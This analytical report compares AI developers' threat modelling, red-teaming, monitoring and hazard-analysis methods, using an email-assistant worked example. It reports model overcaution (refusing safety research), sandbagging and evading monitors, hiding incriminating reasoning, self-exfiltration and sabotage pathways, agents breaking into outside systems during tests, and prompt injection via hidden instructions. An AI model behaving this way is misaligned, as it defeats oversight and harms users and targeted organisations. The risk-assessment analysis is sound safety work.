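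Anthropic now publishes more of its reasoning than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four threat models: production of known chemical or biological weapons, production of novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research and development. It describes each threat and gives the company's view of how likely the damage is and how large it could be.

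Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It names eight pathways, including one in which a model poisons its successors' training data and another in which it copies itself out of the company and operates on its own. Anthropic allows that the model might be making an innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation rather than acting maliciously.

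Anthropic judges the threat of sabotage by how much it could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gives an increase of 50% or more as an example. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2%, a 50% increase would raise it to 3%, and the expected harm would also rise by half. Anthropic uses this reasoning to explain why an indirect threat belongs near the top of its list.

Anthropic also says it looks for threat models that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI has a clear role beyond what other technologies already make possible. It compares each scenario with history and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or done little damage, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. This helps exclude far-fetched scenarios, but it could also lower the priority of failures that only AI can cause, because these have little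 or no history. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally, so an outsider who disagrees with the ranking won't always have a figure to dispute.

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks and developing scenarios, but it only outlines the processes and doesn't set out the scenarios. Readers have to infer them from its capability tiers. For example, the middle tier for cyberattack covers a model that removes the bottlenecks stopping small organisations from attacking on a larger scale. That suggests a scenario about a small criminal group, but OpenAI doesn't say whom the group attacks or how the attack leads to harm.

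Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links scenarios to thresholds more clearly. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each critical threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. It says it has developed specific scenarios for all four of its risk domains, but it doesn't publish them. This matters for at least the CBRN threshold, which depends on how much a model helps actors with low to medium resources "in reference scenarios". Without seeing those scenarios, an outsider can't tell which test results would meet the threshold.

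xAI (2026) has an orderly description of the process and little to show for it. The company compiles a taxonomy of risks, analyses their characteristics, decides which ones are systemic, and develops scenarios and mitigations for those. It says these scenarios list causes, potential harms and mitigations, but it leaves them out of the document. It also promises "state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" without naming one, such as the fault trees that engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes.

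xAI's August 2025 framework gave a more concrete list of five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI worked them out with experts from organisations including SecureBio and RAND. In the June 2026 version, xAI still talks about finding critical steps but no longer lists them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, had two main risk categories, malicious use and loss of control. The June 2026 version has four domains, because xAI split up malicious use and gave manipulation its own domain.

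The Future of Life Institute uses an indicator to compare developers on how they classify known risks, identify unknown ones and model the path to harm. The institute found no specific methods, lists of scenarios or complete risk models in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found no public safety framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The comparison uses documents from 2025, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's Risk Report, which provides some of what was missing. The criticism still largely applies to the documents OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2026.

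In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first in the other five areas. OpenAI ranked first because it ran a broad set of model evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. These are strengths, but a company can test widely without explaining publicly why it chose those tests.

### Who takes part

A developer's own staff do most of the threat modelling and bring in outsiders when they think it appropriate. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, according to the Future of Life Institute. The group also recommends safeguards. OpenAI says its leadership can reject those recommendations and that a board committee oversees the decisions.

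OpenAI has added the European Commission to the outside parties it may consult. Anthropic has drawn on commissioned research, conversations with specialists, and expert forecasters. Google DeepMind mentions its own experts, internal risk taxonomies, and outside research, and says it may involve governments. xAI lists more ways to gather information, including expert panels, surveys, and community consultations.

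Government help matters most when the evidence is secret. Meta says it will necessarily work with government officials on certain catastrophic risks, because they have the specific knowledge needed to assess them properly. A company's biologists can judge whether a model gives good laboratory advice, but they may not know which weapons programmes have failed, or why.

The documents rarely show who attended these discussions, what they proposed or which proposals the company rejected. Developers often promise to involve external experts only "where appropriate". This promise is hard to break, because a developer could claim to have kept it whether it consulted one specialist or forty.

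### Red-teaming for surprises

Threat scenarios describe risks that somebody has already thought of. Finding new risks requires different methods, and this was the weakest part of the frameworks when Stelling and colleagues scored them. Red-teaming is the method developers mention most often, but they use the term for two activities with different purposes.

In red-teaming of safeguards, testers try to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and they list the techniques that worked. This is like the school kitchen hiring someone to try to get a peanut past its allergen checks. If she succeeds, the kitchen learns that its checks are weak. In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore what the model can do and how it behaves, without a fixed harm in mind. This is more like asking her to watch a day's cooking and report anything that worries her. She might notice the shared frying oil, which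 wasn't on the kitchen's list and had no check.

Open-ended red-teaming needs a version of the model, people with varied expertise, and enough time for them to follow up anything odd. It should produce descriptions of unexpected abilities or behaviour, which the developer can turn into threat scenarios. Outsiders can find things the developer missed. Anthropic reports that before it released Claude Opus 4.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found behaviour that Anthropic had missed: the model sometimes refused to take part in certain AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic considers the refusals rare and easy to get around, so this was a small discovery, but an assessor with a fixed list of weapons questions probably wouldn't have made it.

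This kind of testing misses whatever the testers don't think to try. A few dozen people working for two weeks also can't reproduce what happens when millions use a model for a year, or when many copies of it work together. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Meta's loss-of-control scenarios include this case, where performance in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use.

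Much of the red-teaming in the frameworks tests for something the developer chose in advance. Meta starts red-teaming for cyber, chemical and biological risks once a model performs well enough in those areas. xAI tests whether attackers can get around its safeguards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its filters. These exercises can reveal something new by accident, but an auditor who finds "red-teaming" in a developer's records needs to ask what the testers were looking for.

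Two assessors have treated similar evidence differently. The Future of Life Institute accepts that red-teaming and bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, can help Anthropic find unknown threats, but notes that Anthropic's 2025 policy specified no measures for finding new risk domains before deployment. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to open-ended red-teaming and gave almost no credit. The stricter approach seems better, because a bounty for getting past a biological weapons filter mostly attracts people who already know the subject is biological weapons.

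### Expert workshops

Developers can begin workshops before there is a model to test. Meta first writes down what it expects a planned model to do, how it will release the model and how much computing power the model will need, then compares these with existing models. It holds periodic workshops, with outside specialists where relevant, to look for new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios. If participants find one, Meta designs a test for it.

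The Future of Life Institute treats this as Meta's process for finding unknown risks, and it is more specific than anything the institute found in the other four frameworks. But Meta says the format may vary, and it doesn't commit to a number of workshops or a range of expertise. Specialists also tend to see the dangers of their own field, so a workshop of virologists and network engineers might produce excellent scenarios about viruses and networks without discussing the risks of a model managing a pension fund.

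A new risk also has to meet Meta's four criteria for inclusion, one of which is that Meta can define a scenario to simulate. Participants could therefore raise a serious risk that Meta leaves out of the published framework. Meta concedes that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario and that "unknown unknowns" always remain. An auditor can't fairly fail a company for not anticipating everything, but could ask for the list of rejected proposals.

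### Monitoring and incident reports

Once people are using a model, the developer can watch for behaviour that nobody predicted and search usage records, complaints, staff reports and public comment for patterns that suggest a new risk.

Anthropic gives unusually detailed figures on how it monitors its own staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool. For more than 90% of employees, a second model reviews at least 10% of the code edits and commands. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. Software filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In one trial, the reviewing model caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks. This is encouraging for attacks like those in the trial, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviour that nobody thought to include.

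Anthropic also says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. With 10,000 flags a week, it has to set priorities. But a new risk may well fit that description at first, because nobody has yet worked out how it could lead to catastrophe.

Monitoring also comes too late to prevent irreversible harms, and a developer that lets people download a model can't see what they do with it on their own computers.

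Incident data covers things that have already gone wrong, at the developer or elsewhere. xAI uses incident databases when it analyses risks, and OpenAI investigates the root causes of incidents and may hold a retrospective. Meta links incidents most directly to its list of risks. It says that serious incidents and near misses inform the exercises through which it adds risks. Near misses are especially valuable because they show how harm could happen before anyone is harmed, but somebody has to notice and report them.

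### The break-ins of 2026

Two sets of incidents in 2026 allow a rough check on the lists. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as METR reported in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

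OpenAI had a category, loss of control, that broadly fits the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its May framework defines loss of control to include a model that evades its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but it does not list breaking into a computer system among those crimes. OpenAI's cyber category is mainly about people who use a model to attack others, and nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face.

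Anthropic's February report fits less well because it defines sabotage as occurring within an organisation where the model already has access. None of its eight named pathways covers a break-in at an unrelated organisation during a test. In the closest one, a model copies itself out and operates independently. However, Anthropic had allowed for innocent mistakes as a cause.

The other developers' lists would have done no better. Google DeepMind treats cyberattack as misuse by a threat actor, although it has a separate capability level for models that can get around basic oversight. Meta's definition of control includes the ability to contain a model, but its two main loss-of-control outcomes concern evaluation and monitoring. xAI, in a framework that took effect less than two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, called exact loss-of-control scenarios speculative and hard to specify.

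OpenAI had identified loss of control as a risk, but its published framework included no scenario in which a model under test reaches an outsider's systems. An auditor who asked only whether OpenAI had identified the risk would have missed this gap. The scenario is easy to write in hindsight, and no list can contain every event, but the conditions for it were familiar because developers were giving capable agents hacking tasks and relying on the test environment to contain them.

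The changes that developers announced in August were mostly to their practices. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused some training and said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Neither company published a new threat scenario in these announcements, and Anthropic had amended its policy on 8 July, three weeks before it disclosed the breaches.

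## Hazard analysis techniques from other industries

Engineers in a chemical plant or an aircraft factory use hazard analysis techniques, which are written procedures with set questions that a team works through for each part of a system. This way, they don't rely only on somebody thinking of the right scenario in a workshop. Regulators in some of these industries prescribe particular techniques, so an auditor from such an industry would expect to see the worksheets and diagrams they produce.

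The standard IEC 31010 is the usual catalogue. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, used it as the starting point for a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow. They also searched finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and found more than 100 techniques, but IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones. Going by their descriptions and those of Ziosi and colleagues, seven that an auditor is likely to know work as follows:

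| Technique | What the team starts with | What the team does | What the team ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | A description of the system and a list of prompts, such as "timing" and "amount" | Discusses "what if?" questions that a facilitator builds from the prompts | A list of risks, their sources, and existing or proposed safeguards |
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A statement of what each part of the system should do | Applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part | A worksheet of deviations, with causes and consequences |
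| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of the system's parts | Works out how each part could fail, why, and with what effect | A worksheet of failures, sometimes with priority scores |
| Fishbone diagram | One unwanted event and some categories of cause, such as people, equipment and methods | Asks "why?" within each category until the answers stop being useful | A diagram of causes and sub-causes |
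| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Works backwards, joining causes with "and" or "or" | The combinations of causes that produce the event |
| Event tree | One starting event | Works forwards, branching wherever something succeeds or fails | The possible outcomes |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses to avoid, and a diagram of who or what controls what | Works out how each control action could be unsafe, and why | Unsafe actions and scenarios, each linked to a loss |

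STPA is the newcomer, and the only one of the seven that IEC 31010 doesn't list.

### Four techniques on one email assistant

Suppose a building-supplies company with 60 employees gives an AI assistant access to its mailbox and calendar. The assistant answers routine emails and books meetings by itself. The office manager has to approve any draft that mentions money or has an attachment before it is sent, and she decides from a short summary that the assistant writes. An administrator can cut off the assistant's access at any time.

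In a SWIFT session, the office manager, the administrator and someone from sales might spend a morning on the facilitator's questions. "Timing" could lead to "What if the assistant books a site visit while the salesperson is on a plane?", and "amount" to "What if it sends 500 replies in an hour?" Someone who follows computer security might ask what happens if an outsider sends an email with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to forward the customer list. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is probably the most serious hazard in the system. Neither "timing" nor "amount" suggests it, so the group may miss it unless one of them has heard of it.

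For a HAZOP, the group first writes down what each step should do, for example "send the reply to the customer who asked". It then goes through the guidewords:

- **No:** the reply never goes out, and the customer buys elsewhere.
- **More:** the reply goes to everyone on the thread, including a competitor.
- **As well as:** the reply includes another customer's prices.
- **Other than:** the reply goes to a different customer with the same surname.

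The group could find that last hazard without anyone having worried about surnames beforehand. The worksheet is also easy to check, because an auditor who sees no entry for "other than" can ask why the group skipped it. But the group can only identify deviations from a defined task, and staff will soon give the assistant jobs that nobody has defined. For example, a salesperson might ask it to find out why a customer is unhappy, when the company has never decided which emails it should open for that job. The group then can't say whether reading the finance director's messages counts as "more".

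A team doing an FMEA would list the parts: the connection to the mailbox, the connection to the calendar, the approval queue and the AI model. The calendar connection might use the wrong time zone and move every meeting by an hour. The approval queue might stop notifying the office manager, so quotations go unread. To decide what to fix first, the team can score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. If the time-zone fault gets 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 and the notification fault gets 7 × 3 × 8 = 168, the team fixes the notifications first.

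A what-if discussion could easily skip those dull faults. The AI model is harder to cover. Unlike a valve, which can stick open or shut, a model can write almost anything, so its part of the worksheet has no natural end. Prompt injection is also hard to list because each component does what it normally does. The mailbox delivers the malicious email, the model follows an instruction, and the connection sends the result. The team could list "obeys an outsider" as a failure of the model, but probably only if it already knew that models do this.

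To use STPA, the company would first identify the losses it wants to avoid, such as confidential information reaching an outsider. It would then draw a diagram of the controls. The office manager controls the assistant by approving emails, the administrator controls it by cutting off its access, and the assistant controls the mailbox by sending emails.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: it is missing, it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. For example, the office manager might leave an urgent quotation in the queue until the offer lapses, approve an email with the customer list attached, approve a draft that the assistant then changes, or switch off the approval step for a busy afternoon and leave it off.

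The team next looks for reasons this could happen. The office manager might let the customer list through because she sees only the summary, which doesn't mention the attachment. Nothing has broken, so a team doing an FMEA could easily overlook this. It is also easy to fix, since the mail software can show her the recipients and attachments directly.

STPA doesn't help with a loss that nobody listed. If the company lists lost contracts and leaked data but not harm to its staff's health, the team has no reason to study whether an assistant might fill every gap in employees' calendars with meetings.

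A developer could analyse its own safety tests in the same way. Isolating a test environment from the internet is a control, so the team would have to consider what happens when that control is missing. This seems relevant to Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations.

Fishbone diagrams and fault trees are less useful for discovering new harms, because the team has to choose the unwanted event before it begins, but they can reveal new causes of that event. A fault tree for the leaked customer list would have one branch for the hidden instruction, which causes the leak only if a malicious email arrives, the assistant obeys it, and an approval fails. Another branch would cover an employee who picks the wrong address. A bow tie diagram puts the leak in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the safeguards in between.

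### Putting numbers on a chain of events

Engineers can also turn these trees into a calculation. Probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power, combines the likelihood of events with the severity of their consequences. For a single chain of events, the team estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies. These probabilities for the hidden instruction are invented:

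| Step | Probability in one year |
|---|---|
| An outsider emails a hidden instruction to forward the customer list | 0.5 |
| The assistant obeys and drafts the email | 0.2 |
| The office manager approves the draft | 0.1 |
| The recipient uses the list to defraud customers | 0.3 |

The result is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, which means a fraud of this kind about once in 330 years.

Suppose a second expert has watched the office manager clear her queue on a Friday afternoon, and changes the third figure from 0.1 to 0.6. The result rises to 0.018, or about once in 56 years. If the company had decided to accept a risk of at most 1% a year, this one estimate would determine whether it could use the assistant. Disagreements also multiply across steps. If one expert's estimate is three times the other's at all four steps, their results differ by a factor of 81, even if each finds the other's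 estimates fairly reasonable.

The calculation can be wrong even when every estimate looks sensible. A cleverly written email might fool both the assistant and the office manager, and if the experts treat those two steps as independent, their answer will be too low. The calculation also covers only one route to the harm. The employee who picks the wrong address needs a separate calculation, and the total leaves out any route that nobody has thought of.

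When there are no records to count, experts have to estimate the figures. In the Delphi technique, which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend, experts give their estimates, look at the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They can do this anonymously, which makes it easier for junior staff to disagree with a senior colleague. Experts can also give ranges instead of single figures. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the answer could vary. This spread reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the simulation can't correct a mistake they all share.

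### Models without a parts list

Koessler and Schuett chose ten techniques for AI developers and left out five of the seven in the table above. They left out SWIFT because they thought it was too similar to the fishbone method, which gives a team more freedom. They left out HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and event trees because these are traditional hardware techniques that may be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, which arise from interacting technical, economic and political causes.

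A more fundamental objection than the number of causes is that modern AI models can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with a power network, where engineers can diagram the generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates. A model may also fail in a way its designers never anticipated. The paper compares assessing a model to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

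The missing parts list is a problem for FMEA in particular. For HAZOP, the bigger problem is that a model has no fixed purpose. A developer can say that its model should be helpful and avoid harm, but deviations such as "more" or "less" than that are too vague to investigate.

Mylius replies that a team can analyse the system around the model. Input filters, monitoring software and the people who can shut a model down all have defined functions, even if the model doesn't. He used STPA in this way on a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent used inside the company that developed it, and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so this is weak evidence that STPA would add much to a thorough analysis. Mylius also accepts that he might have found the same causes with other systematic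 methods.

Koessler and Schuett are more cautious about STPA. Its inventors claim that it uncovers more causes than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett note that this is contested and that STPA may simply find different causes. They give it their weakest recommendation, "encouraged", mainly because it is slow to learn and apply, and they advise developers to start with bow tie diagrams. Their review suggests uses for the techniques but does not test them on a model.

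Analysing the surrounding system seems most promising for loss of control, where the developer owns most of the safeguards. It is less complete for misuse, because an STPA normally covers only things the organisation has some control over, and someone who gets laboratory advice from a chatbot carries out the remaining steps elsewhere. The developer can analyse how its filters might fail, but it needs a threat scenario for what happens after they do.

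The case for leaving out the older techniques has also weakened since 2023. Koessler and Schuett said that developers should reconsider them if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system, or if one AI system had to keep another in check. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code now involves both kinds of oversight. Whether or not Claude Code counts as dangerous, the monitoring can fail in ways that an FMEA could cover, such as a reviewing model crashing, a filter discarding a real warning, or a researcher being away.

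### Open-ended use

Nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, so Wisakanto and colleagues propose sampling the possibilities systematically. Their taxonomy covers a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the access and surroundings that let it act), and the areas of life in which it could do harm. Assessors develop risk scenarios for each category.

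In bottleneck analysis, one of their methods, assessors suppose that a single aspect of the system reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed. For the email assistant, that aspect could be the ability to draw conclusions from scattered facts. From a few calendar entries and two emails to a solicitor, the assistant might work out that the owners are negotiating a sale of the company, then reveal this in a polite reply about why a director can't meet next Thursday. A team looking for faults would probably miss this hazard because it comes from the assistant's competence. Wisakanto and colleagues also make assessors consider harm from incompetence and from a mixture of the two, as when a system plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

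This approach gives up depth for breadth. According to the paper, "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a first search, but a developer would still need to examine the worst scenarios more closely. The detailed levels of the taxonomy contain only examples, so assessors have to add hazards that suit their own system. Two teams could therefore produce quite different lists from the same categories.

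Experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks down complicated scenarios and records uncertainty, and they asked for exercises to train assessors' judgement beforehand. The accompanying workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, so their feedback is on the design and doesn't show that assessors find more hazards with it.

Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers had still made comparatively little use of established risk management methods for frontier AI. In their view, many safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do or tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to what it can access and the setting where people use it. A model with access to a mailbox, for example, poses different hazards from the same model without it. They class this gap as an implementation shortcoming, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but haven't done it. They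 classify unknown risks and complex interactions differently, because existing techniques capture them poorly. An auditor could therefore fairly press a developer much harder on the access it gives a model than on unknown risks.

Existing lists of risks and incidents help to some extent. Ziosi and colleagues point to several public taxonomies of AI risks and to incident databases, but they also report Koessler and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't. Many of the incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so a team that relied on them might learn which failures attract attention and overlook more common or more serious ones.

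### Estimates without failure data

AI developers cannot estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe from past frequency, as a company that runs thousands of pumps can by counting how often they break. Records from last year's models may also be a poor guide to this year's. Mylius argues that expert judgement expressed in words may suit such cases best, since calculations can be unreliable for events without precedent. Koessler and Schuett also favour qualitative techniques, but think developers should at least attempt numerical estimates, because these make a concern more concrete and easier to compare with others.

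Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands for likelihood and severity. Their likelihood scale has nine levels, the highest covering odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 and the lowest covering odds below one in a trillion. Their severity scale has six. Assessors write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. With broad bands, they don't have to claim to know whether a risk is 0.3% or 0.4%, but they can still disagree about which band applies. The two estimates in the office manager example would still put the fraud in different bands if the boundary were at 1%.

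When team members give widely different estimates, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. The summary also reports the highest risk in each group instead of an average, so that a few mild scenarios don't obscure a severe one. This is a reasonable precaution for catastrophic risks, but it could leave many risks bunched near the top of the scale, which would make it harder to decide what to work on first.

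*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) goes much further in quantifying risk. The project came mainly from SaferAI, which also scored the twelve safety frameworks. The paper presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks per year, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage it does.

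In an invented example, 20 gangs each attack 10 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised each gang's attacks to 15 a year and the success rate to 6%, the total would be $18 million. Neither change looks dramatic by itself, but together they increase the harm by 80%, which a capability threshold can't show.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to work out the risk when attackers use little or no AI. It then needed to translate test results into changes in the four factors. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what an AI system with a given score on a hacking test would mean for attackers. They did this twice, with a discussion in between. The team also tried using language models as simulated experts to produce estimates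 on a larger scale, and a human expert checked their estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. All four factors contributed, and neither beginners nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. A developer whose threat scenarios mostly involve beginners may therefore miss increases in risk from skilled attackers.

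The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. Their estimates also varied more for harder hacking tasks. The method's results are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which developers most need to assess.

The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and a lower total risk. They were also less uncertain, particularly about more capable AI, but that may only mean they agreed with each other. If the human experts were closer to the truth, results that rely on simulated experts are probably too low.

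Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, but argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. The email assistant example supports this argument. If one expert calls the risk "low" and another calls it "moderate", they may argue at length without finding out why they differ. If they give numbers, they can see that they disagree only about the office manager, and the company can settle the question by putting 50 fake drafts in her queue.

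It is harder to test the chance that a terrorist group will try to make a pathogen. Koessler and Schuett also left out Monte Carlo simulation as a technique in its own right because it tends to underweight rare, severe events. This matters more for an attack that might happen once and kill thousands than for ransomware, which criminals use all the time. A developer that applied SaferAI's approach to biological weapons would need to examine the worst outcomes as well as the average.

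### Time and expertise

Mylius argues that a team can save time on STPA by restricting it to the losses it cares about most and reusing much of the analysis when the product changes. Developers might otherwise consider it too slow for a company that releases models every few months. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. According to the pilot's report, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small amount of work, but one of the report's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the pilot concerned the reliability of a service rather than catastrophic harm.

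Mylius also suggests that language models could take over some of the work, because a systematic technique divides it into small, well-defined tasks. He acknowledges that some researchers consider this use of AI experimental. A developer that used its own model to look for hazards in that model could also miss some because of the model's blind spots.

Mylius proposes that one or two people at a developer spend a few weeks learning STPA, apply it to a single threat model, and compare the results with what the company's current methods had found. They would also record the effort required and the number of serious new scenarios. This trial would provide better evidence than another example on paper, especially if a second team tried a quicker technique such as SWIFT on the same system. Mylius also recommends that developers describe or reference their hazard analysis method in their safety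 frameworks. An auditor would then know which worksheets to ask for.

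## How test results become risk levels and decisions

After identifying a risk and writing a threat scenario for it, a developer has to decide whether to continue training a particular model and whether to release it. Most frameworks follow roughly the same order: the developer tests the model, compares the results with a capability threshold, adds the safeguards that the threshold requires, judges how much risk is left, and decides. OpenAI did this fairly publicly in August and September 2026 with Astra, a model that turned out to be very good at breaking into computers.

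### Astra, from test to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit today's attackers. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, because the model could do damage before any customer has used it.

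OpenAI described several tests of Astra in its September announcement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A model can get a perfect score because it saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built another version from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

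On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the Critical threshold had been reached. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. The threshold's definition requires "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's account of the expert tests covers only one browser and one operating system. The conclusion seems sensible, but someone had to judge that this evidence was enough, and a developer keen to release its model could have argued that two systems are not "many".

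OpenAI then needed safeguards against people using Astra for attacks, and against Astra attacking someone without being asked. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets around them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added software that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it.

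OpenAI judged that these measures would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no number for the risk that would remain. The blog ailabwatch had already complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

Some of OpenAI's own evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI notes that these results mostly come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.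 In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, for example, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that hides its misbehaviour better could also receive fewer flags, so this result is hard to interpret on its own.

Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

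It isn't entirely clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. Its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of its new controls and stopped some training for two weeks, but it continued smaller-scale work. It could argue that the rule didn't apply yet, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached". It also says new requirements were in place before it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. An auditor would need to know when OpenAI specified the Critical standard and what work continued before then.

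### Decisions before release

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any decision about release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. In any framework built on capability thresholds, the developer chooses safeguards according to how capable it thinks the model is, so an estimate that is too low leaves the model without the safeguards it needs.

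OpenAI now relies less on getting that estimate right. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

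By November, OpenAI was reviewing models at three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one:

- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments without live internet access. It relies mostly on this isolation and on monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for practical work. The model has access to more systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls around it.
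- **External deployment.** OpenAI makes the model available to customers.

Making several decisions over time is better than making one large decision just before release, and it should leave an auditor with a dated series to examine. It's less clear who takes part in these decisions. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and board committee "may" review and oversee them, so an auditor couldn't object if neither body took part in a particular one.

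Safeguards at the research stage have failed once since the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

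### What a threshold leaves out

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, still classified as Critical, with safeguards that it believed had dealt with the risk. The classification describes what the model can do. Risk, as the safety standards define it, also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access, how well their targets defend themselves, and how much damage the misuse would do.

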